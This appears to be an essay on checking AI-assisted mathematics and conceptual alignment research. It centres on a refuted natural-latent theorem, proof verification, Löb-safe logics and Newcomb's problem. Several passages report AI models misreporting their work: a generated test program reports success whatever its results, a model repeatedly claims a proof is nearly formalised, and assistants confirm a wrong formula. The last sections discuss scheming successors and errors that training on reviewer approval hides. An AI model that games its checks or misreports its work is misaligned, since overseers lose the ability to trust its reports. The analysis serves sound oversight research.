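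By then they had worked through the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. One of them was "totally convinced" that the program was at fault and spent a full day looking for the bug. They recomputed the example with sympy, a mathematics library that can carry as many digits as a calculation needs, and the violation remained. They found the mistake in the second step only after that.

Wentworth and Lorell had also seen counterexamples like these, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but had attributed them to numerical error. Their post plotted the new error against the sum of the two old ones, and the largest ratio was about 4. From this they inferred a bound of about 8ε, slightly below the 9ε they had proved. They thought the plot's irregularities came from occasional failures of the search program.

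It was reasonable to suspect rounding errors. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits, and one of the counterexamples used probabilities near 10⁻⁹⁰. Harwood and Gillen did have rounding errors in their first program, and one of them later noticed that sympy sometimes loses precision without warning. But four people had a proof they believed and a computation that disagreed with it, and all four at first blamed the computation.

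In the first reply to the refutation, one of the proof's authors also defended the proof. Gillen and Harwood had shown that a term the approximation leaves out does not shrink under scaling. The author replied that this term is multiplied by P(x), which does shrink, so the flaw was not obviously fatal. The product does go to zero, but the quantity it is meant to correct goes to zero at the same rate. After looking at the code and the mathematics again, the proof's authors agreed that the step was wrong.

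When Wentworth and Lorell adjusted the numbers in the counterexample they had received, they found that the ratio could grow without limit, so no larger constant would make the theorem true.

Another reader of the post had commented that the scaling step felt "like magic", which made them a little suspicious, though everything else made sense. The suspicion was reasonable, but the mistake was in using the scaling together with the approximation. Someone who checked each separately would have found the scaling valid and recognised the approximation as a textbook formula.

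### What depended on the theorem

Wentworth and Lorell study natural latents, variables that capture what different parts of a system have in common. A stochastic natural latent may include noise that can't be recovered from the observations. A deterministic one can be approximately recovered from either observation alone, which makes it much easier to work with. They had offered a bounty for a proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, and had spent most of four months on the problem themselves.

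The resampling theorem was the missing piece, and on 22 August 2025 they published the main result in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They closed the bounty, planned to largely abandon stochastic latents and expected to build nearly all their later work in this area on the result. Readers congratulated them, and one who posted a helpful summary mentioned having read only the recap of the problem.

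After the refutation, the authors were more than 80 per cent confident that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory. Gillen and Harwood were more hopeful. A week's search had found no counterexamples to the main result, so the result might be true even though its proof had failed.

The repair began within days. The authors first conjectured a general rule for how errors add up when one forces a distribution to satisfy several conditions in turn. Lorell refuted the most general version numerically. For the two redundancy conditions, an evening's exchange with a language model led to a short proof that if forcing each condition separately introduces errors a and b, forcing one after the other introduces an error of at most a + b. The repair was only partial, because this result averages the error over the original distribution. The failed theorem had averaged it over the resampled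 distribution, where an outcome that was almost impossible under the original can matter much more.

On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a replacement theorem that measures errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two distributions from their mean. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the geometric argument works without approximation. If the original errors are ε₁ and ε₂, the remaining error after resampling is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both equal ε, the bound is 9ε, the same as before but for a different quantity. Lorell was unsure whether the new measure was the right one for the wider theory.

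One reader asked a language model to write programs that would look for counterexamples to the new theorem. The programs found none, but the reader admitted not having read the code. The first program always ends by reporting that all examples verify the theorem, regardless of its test results. The second replaces every probability below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰, so it could not have detected a failure like the one near 10⁻⁹⁰.

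### How often errors go unnoticed

This case shows that competent, motivated people can go through a false proof line by line and be satisfied with it, but we can't tell from it how often that happens. People found the error because they wanted to build on the theorem and could test it on a laptop. An error in a theorem that nobody used, or in one about an endless series of successors, might have gone undetected much longer. Nobody knows how many readers checked the proof and missed the problem, rather than trusting the proof or skipping it.

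Errors have lasted for decades in other fields too. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) uses three papers whose mistakes its author had helped to correct or point out. A 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota contained a wrong proof, which Kocherlakota and a co-author replaced in 2023. The proposition was true under its original assumptions. A second paper, published in 2018, used the word "bubble" inconsistently, and its model has no bubbles under the standard definition. The third needed a stronger assumption. The author chose these papers for their known mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are either.

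Estimating how often papers contain errors requires a sample chosen before anyone knows which papers are wrong. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes such a study, in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from mathematics preprints and searched for explicit counterexamples. The study reported major errors, meaning a central claim needed reworking, in about 6 per cent of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026. Another 30 per cent had an error with a simple repair, and in 28 per cent the theorem was false if read literally but its intended meaning was clear. Among 137 papers from August and September 2026, the rate of major errors fell to 1.5 per cent (two papers).

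Tim Gehrunger, one of the study's authors, thinks the likely explanation is that mathematicians now run an AI check before posting. Gehrunger also mentions the possibility that recent papers contain more AI-written arguments, whose errors may be harder for a model to detect.

The method can only find theorems that are false. It would have caught the resampling theorem, but it would miss a broken proof of a true theorem. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes such a case. Castillo-Ramirez asked an AI model to check a 2023 paper he had co-written, and it found a mistake in the proof of one theorem, though the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same mistake months earlier. The model also flagged five mistakes in a few dozen published papers by various authors, and all five were real. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many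 it missed, and notes that many errors are known to specialists but never reported in print.

Even a low error rate matters for a theory made of many results. If a theory depends on 20 theorems and each has an independent 6 per cent chance of a major error, the chance that at least one has a major error is 71 per cent. With a 1.5 per cent chance per theorem, it is still 26 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the error rate in agent foundations, where each result has few expert readers.

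### Proofs written by AI

In September 2025 Feldman and Karbasi tried the "Gödel Test", their name for testing whether a model can prove simple conjectures that nobody has yet proved. They gave GPT-5 five problems in combinatorial optimisation. It produced nearly correct proofs for the three easier ones and failed on the other two. At that stage, specialists had to find and repair the flaws in even the nearly correct proofs.

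A year later, OpenAI posted a far larger batch of 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, and it withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two borrowed from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that one error spreading to three papers was no surprise and that there were probably more errors to find.

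Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, which is less than half of one per cent, but that counts only the errors people noticed on the first day. According to Xena, about 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, and the three withdrawn papers had none. This is only weak evidence that Lean kept errors out of the rest, because all three failed for the same reason. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts by problem instead of by paper and reports a complete Lean certificate for 42 per cent of the 372 problems, so readers had only a prose argument for the majority.

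Mistakes have also been found in other AI-written papers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions survived revision, but the resampling theorem did not.

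Repeated AI checks also missed major errors. In one case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro wrote a proof for a mathematician named Tang and a second AI tool reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three more AI reviews found nothing, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it. In another case, an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years, passed twelve rounds of checks with several leading models. OSVerify found an error that affected three places and suggested how to fix them. Twelve clean reports are much weaker evidence that a proof is correct if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

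Good presentation can also mislead. In June 2026 an economist reported on three ways of using language models to do economic theory, all tested on one problem about designing incentives against grade inflation. The first was a single careful pass, the second set a model that proposed proofs against a model that tried to refute them, and the third used a larger team of agents with a reviewer who could reject work. None produced exactly the mechanism requested, which may not exist. The proposer and refuter caught three of their own false claims. The output that looked most finished had been verified the least. One problem is too few to establish a general rule, but human reviewers often treat a clean layout and confident prose as signs of care, and a model can easily produce both.

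### AI help in agent foundations

In March 2026, Wentworth and Lorell found language models mainly useful for recalling known facts. Lorell tried to give a model a task at least once a day. It could often write useful code and occasionally finished a proof that was conceptually simple but technically dense. For anything novel, the models were almost always useless, because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

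Five months later, a model-assisted proof settled the problem that neither of them had solved. According to an update to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, its authors could not repair the invalid step, but a new proof appeared a year later. Lorell had spent about a month trying different ways to get language models to write and formalise a proof, and published one in Lean in August 2026. It shows that some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. The factor in the refuted argument was 9, and numerical experiments suggest that the true value is about 2.

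The checking went better here than in 2025. Another researcher had already written a formal version of the conjecture without AI, and used a small amount of extra code to link Lorell's proof to it. The researcher then ran the result through comparator, so nobody had to trust an AI system's account of what it had proved.

One researcher had a worse experience after prompting Claude Fable on the same problem for about two weeks in the background of other work. The model claimed a similar result, but the researcher didn't trust it and asked for a Lean version. After a week of hearing that only a couple more sessions were needed, the researcher gave up. The model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and it was no longer clear how much of the argument was real.

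A third researcher used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observations. The researcher read the formal statements and definitions and was happy with them, but then noticed, with some embarrassment, that the result covered a different kind of natural latent than they had intended. They later added the missing case.

Lorell did not write the new proof out in prose, and joked that it wasn't fit to show people. Others have since used more AI help to reduce the constant from 1,771 to 96. One of the people working on it would like a proof that gets close to the best possible constant, because the existing proofs probably rely on arguments that don't explain why the theorem is true.

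## Questions that neither proof nor experiment settles

The claim that natural latents are a good way to describe what the parts of a system have in common is conceptual, so people have to judge it by argument. Even a short proof with the best possible constant would not establish it. A theory of reflective reasoning depends on such claims in its choice of definitions and, even more, in its choice of requirements for a trustworthy agent.

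### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the simplest kind, they try to improve a score. Someone training a language model, for example, can measure whether a change to the training method makes the model better at predicting text from the internet. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, a biologist can ask whether an experiment's design was sound, whether the explanation fits the other data and what it predicts, but has no single score for the experiment. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because mathematicians have strong, well-established ways to check a proof. In conceptual research, people can't rely on experiments or formal methods. They think, argue and come to a view, but never get to see the answer. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

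This classification depends on how people can check a result, not on how much original thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. An idea can move from one category to another. Ancient Greek philosophers could only argue about whether matter consists of atoms, but in 1908 Jean Perrin tested the idea by measuring how tiny grains spread out in water.

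A forecast about 2040 has a definite answer, but someone who has to act on it in 2027 can judge it only by argument. Carlsmith therefore asks which tests people have when they need to evaluate the work. If people will use a theory to approve an AI system's successor, only tests they can run before approving the successor count.

One piece of research can combine mathematics with conceptual claims. Carlsmith's list of conceptual alignment research includes the 2016 paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Mathematicians can check the paper's many theorems in the usual way, but that doesn't settle whether its definition captures good reasoning.

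Carlsmith considers the human record in conceptual research fairly weak, because disagreements are common and last a long time. Philosophers often agree about which papers are good, even when they disagree about the answers. That agreement could help developers train an AI system to write philosophy at the level of the best human work. But a first-rate paper can still be wrong, and people who rely on a theory to approve successors need the theory to be right.

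*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* is more hopeful. It argues that people in every field find it hard to judge the value of research, and that other fields also need new concepts, though AI safety may need them more than most. Neuroscience, for example, has a great deal of data and too little theory. People can judge whether an AI safety paper is technically correct, and whether its method works under a given set of assumptions, about as well as they can in other fields. The only harder step is judging whether those assumptions are valid and whether the work will make AI safer.

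This is a good reason to expect AI companies to work on the problem, since they need better judgement of research in many fields. It is less reassuring about a theory of reflective reasoning, because that last step is most of what remains to be checked once a proof assistant has accepted the proofs. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call such work "fuzzy tasks" in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, and warn that automating it could produce convincing but dangerously misleading safety assessments.

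### Whether the definitions fit real agents

Experiments can partly settle whether a theory's model of an agent is adequate. If the theory defines an agent as something whose preferences stay the same when someone rewords a question, researchers can test whether today's AI systems fit that definition. They can only argue about whether future systems will fit it.

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Researchers try to understand agents, which are part of the real world, almost entirely by proving theorems, but they don't yet know which mathematical objects the theorems should be about. Altair has never felt the need for an experiment. Powerful agents don't exist yet, creating them would be too dangerous, and current AI models don't show the behaviour that Altair wants to understand. In Altair's view, people already have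 enough information about agents and need to understand it better.

Altair takes the theory of computation as a model. Once researchers had a good definition of a computer, they could prove important results without checking each one against a machine. People invented general-purpose programming languages before building a general-purpose computer, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers.

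A critic in the discussion of Altair's essay thinks computation may be an exception, because most elegant mathematics turns out not to describe the world and people forget the pieces that don't. The critic also points out that researchers can already study two sorts of imperfect agent, human beings and current AI systems. If a theory explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first very powerful AI. Researchers can learn how far a given system behaves like an agent only by observing it.

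Another participant defends Altair's approach by listing ideas that came from philosophical or mathematical thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. They argue that most experiments fail too, so a low success rate is no reason to give up on theory, especially when its successes have been so valuable. The critic answers that the ideas about nature on this list succeeded because scientists tested them, corrected them and threw out the mistaken ones.

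The history of computation supports the critic more than Altair's account suggests. Turing wrote the 1936 paper to answer a question in logic, but defended its definition of computation by describing how a person calculates with pencil and paper, which gave him a familiar example to compare the definition with. The closest equivalents for reflective reasoning are people who plan for their later selves and AI agents that hand over work to other agents. A definition of trust that fitted neither would be hard to defend, and even one that fitted both might fail for a successor with abilities that neither has.

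### A logic that tries to avoid Löb's theorem

Choosing requirements is harder than choosing definitions, because people may disagree about what an agent ought to do even when they agree about what it will do. A proposed way around the Löbian obstacle shows the point at which people can no longer check a theory and have to use their judgement.

Philosophers and game theorists often describe agents with a formal logic of knowledge and belief. Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ". The most popular logics use principles such as these:

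- **Truth:** Kφ → φ. Whatever the agent knows is true.
- **Belief consistency:** Bφ → ¬B¬φ. The agent never believes both a sentence and its opposite.
- **Positive introspection:** Kφ → KKφ, and similarly for belief. An agent that knows something knows that it knows it.
- **Distribution:** K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), and similarly for belief. The agent can draw conclusions from what it knows.
- **Necessitation:** if the logic proves φ, then it also proves Kφ and Bφ.

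Distribution, positive introspection, necessitation and the principle that whatever an agent knows is true (Kφ → φ) each seem reasonable for an ideal thinker. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that they conflict if the agent can also think about sentences that refer to themselves, such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2." Such sentences, together with the first three principles, are enough to prove Löb's theorem for knowledge, just as for provability. Since the logic also contains Kφ → φ for every φ, the theorem implies that the agent knows every sentence, including the false ones.

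The same thing happens with belief. By belief consistency, the agent doesn't believe ⊥, so B⊥ → ⊥ holds. By necessitation, the agent believes B⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem it believes ⊥, which contradicts belief consistency.

Ahrenbach's solution is to drop positive introspection, so that agents can know something without knowing that they know it. It adds a weaker principle called reasonable belief, Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ, which means that an agent never believes φ while believing that it doesn't know φ. Ahrenbach considers the stronger principle Bφ → BKφ, by which an agent takes all its beliefs to be knowledge, but rejects it as overconfident. The stronger principle would also bring back positive introspection for belief. A second version of the logic has an even weaker principle, Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ, which means that an agent that believes φ doesn't know that it doesn't know φ.

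A computer could confirm much of this, including that reasonable belief implies the weaker principle, that neither logic implies positive introspection, and that both logics are consistent as long as they contain no self-referential sentences. Deleting every K and B from the axioms turns truth and reasonable belief into φ → φ. The other axioms also become tautologies, and no rule leads from them to a contradiction. But the same argument works for the older logics, which were replaced because adding self-referential sentences made them inconsistent.

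Self-reference still makes the new logics inconsistent, because they keep Truth and necessitation for knowledge. Let ψ be the sentence "I do not know this sentence", so that ψ ↔ ¬Kψ.

1. Suppose the agent knows ψ. By Truth, ψ holds, so the agent does not know ψ, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So the agent does not know ψ.
3. Since ψ is equivalent to ¬Kψ, the logic has now proved ψ.
4. By necessitation, the agent knows ψ, which contradicts step 2.

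The argument never uses positive introspection, so dropping that principle doesn't help. Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963. It doesn't apply to belief, which has no Truth axiom, so Ahrenbach's change helps more with belief than with knowledge.

The theorem that the logics are "Löb-safe" is still true. Ahrenbach defines a logic as Löb-safe if it lacks one of the ingredients of Löb's theorem, and both of these logics lack one. A proof assistant would accept the theorem, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that agents using these logics can reason safely about themselves.

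Even if someone repaired the knowledge axioms as well, people would still have to decide whether a rational agent should reason this way. Ahrenbach argues that a realistic agent has incomplete information and should be modest about whether its beliefs amount to knowledge. That seems right for people. A student can know the answer to an exam question while thinking it is only a guess.

Giving up positive introspection is less obviously right for a machine than for a person. A program that keeps its beliefs in a list can look up whether a sentence is on it, so positive introspection about belief may be easier for the program. Agents that rely on formal proof can't avoid the principle. If a theory such as ZFC proves φ, it can also prove that it does, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. The weaker axioms therefore don't describe Fallenstein and Soares's agent, whose difficulties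 were the original problem.

The new logics also don't imply that an agent believes its own beliefs to be generally true, which a theory of reflective reasoning is supposed to provide. An agent could know that its successor will use the same logic and act on its beliefs, and still have no general reason to expect those beliefs to be true. Readers could disagree about whether this is sensible modesty or leaves the problem unsolved.

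Another option is to drop Truth and keep positive introspection. The logic of provability does this, and programs that use it can cooperate with one another. Ahrenbach keeps Truth for knowledge because nearly all philosophers have held that nobody can know something false, and abandoning that view would need a strong philosophical defence. The mathematics shows that an agent can't satisfy every principle at once, but it doesn't show which one to give up.

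### Newcomb's problem

Questions like this can stay open for a long time, even among experts who know all the arguments. The best example is Newcomb's problem, from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is nearly always right has already guessed what the player will do. If the predictor expected the player to take only the closed box, that box contains $1,000,000. Otherwise it is empty.

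One-boxers say the player should take only the closed box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, players who take one box receive $990,000 on average, and those who take both receive $11,000. Two-boxers point out that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and that taking both boxes gives the player $1,000 more in either case.

Both calculations are correct, so a proof assistant would accept both. The two sides disagree about which one should guide the choice. One-boxers treat a choice as evidence about what the predictor has done, while two-boxers count only what the choice will cause.

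An experiment wouldn't settle Newcomb's problem either. Anyone can run the game with computer programs as the players and a predictor that reads their code. A program that takes only the closed box will leave with $1,000,000, and one that takes both will leave with $1,000. But both sides already expect that result, and two-boxers explain it by saying that the predictor rewards irrational players.

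The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers included Newcomb's problem in large surveys of their profession in 2009 and 2020. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the 2020 survey, reports that 39 per cent of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, and 31 per cent towards taking one. The rest were undecided or gave some other answer. Specialists were much more united, with 73 per cent of 48 decision theorists favouring two boxes and 21 per cent favouring one.

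It is unclear whether to trust the specialists, because the figures don't explain why they differ from everyone else. They may understand the arguments better, or the field may attract and train people who already lean towards two boxes. Of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who sent in answers in 1974, about 74 per cent would have taken one box. The commentary's author, who favours one-boxing, calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong". Among decision theorists in the departments that can be compared with 2009, two-boxing had become even more popular by 2020, though the comparison rests on only 31 people in the first survey and 22 in the second.

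A theory of reflective reasoning has to address Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent that counts only what its choices cause learns that a predictor will examine it tomorrow. If it rewrites itself today as a one-boxer, that will cause the predictor to put a million dollars in the box. By its own standards, it should make the change, so its way of deciding doesn't tile. One-boxers see this as a serious fault in that way of deciding. A two-boxer can answer that it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational, for instance to gain a million dollars. A reviewer could confirm every step of a proof that some rival theory tiles, and would still have to decide whether tiling is a good reason to follow that theory's advice about the boxes.

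The work of judging such arguments is also hard to share. Mathematicians regularly use published theorems without repeating the proofs. Philosophers are notoriously reluctant to defer to one another's published work, according to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), LSE's announcement of a paper by Lewis Ross. If reviewers of a theory behave like philosophers, each will want to go through the conceptual arguments personally.

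### How people would recognise a right answer

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai (2019) compares philosophy with mathematics. Someone can end a mathematical debate by producing a proof, perhaps after a few more rounds in which others find flaws and the author fixes them, but in philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every question.

Dai compares philosophy to a kind of computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can go back and change its earlier output. The computer has solved a problem once it has the right answer and makes no more changes, but someone watching can't tell whether the current answer is final. Philosophers are in much the same position, since a new argument might always change their minds. It would be encouraging if an AI-written theory went five years without a serious objection, but one could still appear later.

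Developers could try to train an AI system to make these judgements for us. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both in response to past arguments. Imitating the evaluations may not be too difficult, and developers could then search for the ideas their system rates most highly. But this shortcut would leave out the other two parts, which are harder to imitate because there are few examples of how people come up with new ideas and nobody can directly observe how a thinker's standards change. Dai sees no way to be confident that it wouldn't end in disaster.

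Dai would prefer to understand philosophical reasoning at least as well as people now understand mathematics and science. In a later comment, Dai hopes for an account of the right way to reflect on such questions, convincing enough that everyone ends up agreeing with it. This standard is very demanding, and nobody has met it even for Newcomb's problem, which takes one paragraph to state. Universal agreement also would not prove that the account was right.

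In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog grants that people generally can't verify answers to philosophical questions, but still thinks AI systems may be able to do good philosophy. In an exchange published by the research organisation Forethought, one participant suggests testing AI systems on philosophical cases where people are confident of the right view. Another replies that good reasoning involves more than extending a list of approved answers, and that people should also ask whether the principles an AI follows are plausible in themselves.

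Both tests seem worth using, and a system that failed either would be a poor choice to write a theory of trust. The tests are less useful for questions people have no confident view on. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them, and how to trust a much more capable successor may well be one of these.

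### Tests that can refute a theory

Researchers still have several ways to show that a conceptual claim is wrong. One is a thought experiment, which shows what an agent following a theory would do in an unusual situation. The result counts against the theory only if people are more confident that the action is wrong than that the theory is right. In Newcomb's problem, for example, two-boxers know that their advice leaves players with less money, and they accept that result.

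A thought experiment is much stronger evidence when everyone agrees about the answer. Nobody defends an agent that forever puts off pressing a button, so a theory that permits this behavior is wrong, however elegant. If an AI-written theory handles every known case of this kind, that may only be because the AI had read about them.

In the discussion of Dai's essay, one participant proposes building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with examples of human reasoning kept out of their training. Dai answers that the models could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has thought of yet. People wouldn't know to test for those failures.

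An impossibility theorem can rule out a theory before anyone studies its details, by showing that no consistent theory can have all the properties its author claims. Löb's theorem rules out a theory with complete trust in itself, and Montague's result rules out a logic with Truth, necessitation and the self-referential sentence ψ. Proof assistants can check both arguments. But a reviewer who learns that a theory avoids every known impossibility still doesn't know whether its author gave up the right property.

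Another test is whether people who start from different ideas arrive at the same definition. In 1936 Alonzo Church published a definition of computation based on rules for rewriting formulas, and Turing published one based on an imaginary machine with a paper tape. The two definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions, which helped persuade mathematicians that both had captured what it means to compute something. If two definitions of a trustworthy successor classify some agent differently, either at least one is wrong or the researchers have different ideas of trust.

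Agreement between two definitions is weaker evidence, because both may leave out the same thing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, and Leonard Savage in 1954, used different axioms of rational choice, and all concluded that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Yet one-boxers and two-boxers can both claim to do that, since they calculate expected utility differently. Agreement between copies of the same AI model would be even weaker evidence, because their definitions would not be independent.

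No combination of these tests can confirm that a theory has the right requirements. If a theory passed them all, nobody would yet know how to fault it. That would be an achievement, and in ethics and law people often have to act on nothing better. But people can usually change a law that turns out badly, and they may not be able to replace a successor after they have handed control to it.

### Whether a new idea becomes checkable once someone presents it

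Readers of Carlsmith's essay debated in the comments whether conceptual work is hard only until somebody has the right idea. The debate began with an example from biology.

One reader wanted to know how long cells take to reabsorb certain signalling molecules after nerve cells release them. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The reader believes the shorter figure comes from measuring how quickly the molecules leave the gap between two cells and assuming that they leave because cells reabsorb them. The reader thinks most of them actually drift away.

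Repeating the experiments would not reveal this, because each would give the same result as before. A scientist who relied only on experiments might decide that biology is messy and that measurements depend on the method. To make progress, someone has to suspect that one experiment isn't measuring what its authors think. The reader concludes that normal science depends heavily on conceptual work, and that an AI system trained mainly on feedback from experiments and proofs could be bad at it.

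Carlsmith agrees that science requires a lot of conceptual thinking, but distinguishes having an idea from checking it. If an AI suggested that the molecules were drifting away, biologists could probably find a way to test that. The same would be true of many ideas in alignment research. People don't need to think of these ideas themselves, as long as the AI does and people can test them.

The reader's best reply concerns ideas that an AI system fails to mention. Someone who asks it whether a paper lacks an important concept can usually check a concept it names, but can't confirm that nothing is missing if it says the paper looks fine. The reader has had language models praise a piece of work and overlook a basic confusion in it. So people could reward an AI for ideas they can check and still not know how many it misses.

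Carlsmith answers that the same difficulty arises when an AI system suggests a better design for a language model. Developers can test the design and make good use of it, even though they can't verify that the AI hasn't overlooked a better one. People need an AI that suggests ideas about as well as the best human researchers do, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build one. Another participant suggests that it might be enough for an AI to mention every consideration it already knows about, or to overlook little more than human researchers do. Carlsmith accepts that all this would be much harder if the AI were deliberately withholding ideas.

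Carlsmith's comparison is convincing when overlooking an idea only means missing an improvement. A company that overlooks a better design ends up with a slower or more expensive model, but it still knows how well that model performs. Overlooking an objection to a theory is worse, because the objection may show that the theory is wrong.

Ahrenbach's logics illustrate where Carlsmith's reply helps and where it doesn't. Once someone mentions the sentence "I do not know this sentence", anybody can verify in four steps that it leads to a contradiction, as Carlsmith would expect. If nobody mentions it, a reviewer could read a whole paper about self-reference and agree with each theorem without ever thinking of that sentence. After reviewers accept the proof of the contradiction, they still have to choose between giving up Truth, giving up necessitation and forbidding the agent to think about such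 sentences. Carlsmith's reply doesn't help with that choice, because reviewers can examine every option and still disagree about which is best.

Another participant thinks outside evidence also helps a field reach agreement. A few perceptive scientists may work out the truth early from hints and indirect evidence, then keep gathering more until the others give in, as geologists did for plate tectonics. Philosophers can't settle disputes this way, so bad ideas can survive indefinitely, and the people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others who agree. Reviewers who disagreed about the requirements in an AI-written theory would have the same problem, and might have to decide whether to use the theory before they reached agreement.

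## Why a wrong theory might persuade its reviewers

Reviewers of an AI-written theory might also agree with one another and all be wrong. A persuasive error is a mistake that competent reviewers accept because the work containing it looks correct. It can arise without any intention to deceive. Suppose an AI system makes ten kinds of mistake equally often, and reviewers recognize nine of them and reject any work that contains one. Training on their verdicts will tend to remove those nine. The system then makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the reviewers miss all of them. Because they now approve everything, their approval no longer helps distinguish correct work from flawed work.

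### Five reasons to expect hidden errors

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed this danger in May 2026. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to decide whether the next is safe to deploy. The research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). They argue that people could confidently deploy a dangerous system even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming. That is worse than finding no solution, because people would then know that they didn't have one.

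A wrong theory might persuade its reviewers because checking it involves tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much a test of honesty reveals about a system's later behaviour, or combining many uncertain results into a single probability. In science, later work usually corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Their mistake did little harm in the decades it lasted, but people who wrongly approve a powerful successor may not get a chance to correct theirs.

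Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors could be harder to catch than human ones. They are writing about safety assessments and count proving a theorem among the tasks with clear criteria, so their reasons apply to only some parts of a theory of reflective reasoning.

**Training on approval.** Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but training adjusts an AI system towards it much more directly. This matters a great deal for definitions, requirements and the prose that explains them, though not for formal proofs, because a proof assistant's kernel ignores style. Reviewers already know to reject a theory whose agent puts off pressing a button forever. Training on those rejections could eliminate that example but leave theories with the same fault in a form that nobody has described. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may eventually invent the measures of success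 that other agents work towards, so that one flawed measure affects everything built on it. A flawed definition of "trustworthy" would likewise affect every part of a theory that relies on it.

AI systems may make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. An AI agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, revealing to the model being tested that it is taking a test. A human researcher is unlikely to do this. In the mathematical work described in *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), AI assistants correctly evaluated Beta functions, a type of integral, but dropped factorials in simpler sums. A referee who concentrates on the difficult steps could easily miss that. The assistants also gave a wrong formula with complete confidence and confirmed it when asked to verify it.

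Unfamiliar work can be correct, and its mistakes can be easy to repair. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 apparent errors in proofs by Claude Opus and confirmed 26. The other three were false alarms from an AI judge, which had compared the proofs with a longer human one and objected to a missing case that the statement didn't require. The model produced a correct proof in all 26 confirmed cases after receiving a summary of the error.

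A proof assistant would catch a dropped factorial, but not a strange definition, such as one that gives an action an expected utility of 0 when the sum doesn't converge.

**Correlated errors.** Copies of a model share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is safe, all relying on the same account of how AI systems behave. For illustration, if each paper has a separate 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, but it rises to 10 per cent if all ten depend on a single assumption with a 10 per cent chance of being false.

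This matters less for theorems, because one valid proof is enough and nobody has to add up the evidence. It matters more when AI systems also do the reviewing. In the paper *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI agent drafted a mathematical document and then simulated peer reviews of it. A human expert found many mistakes that those reviews had missed, including absent or slightly wrong definitions. But the expert had not realised that one property, minimality, needed stating until the agent's work drew attention to it.

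**Volume.** More research contains more errors in total, and reviewers with a lot to check may rush. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct. Its author would not rely on such a system, and would prefer one that wrote ten papers a year, each with a formal proof. Volume is a smaller problem for a theory of reflective reasoning, because reviewers need to approve only one theory and a computer can check its proofs. But if the evidence that the theory is realistic came from thousands of AI-run experiments, reviewers would face the full problem.

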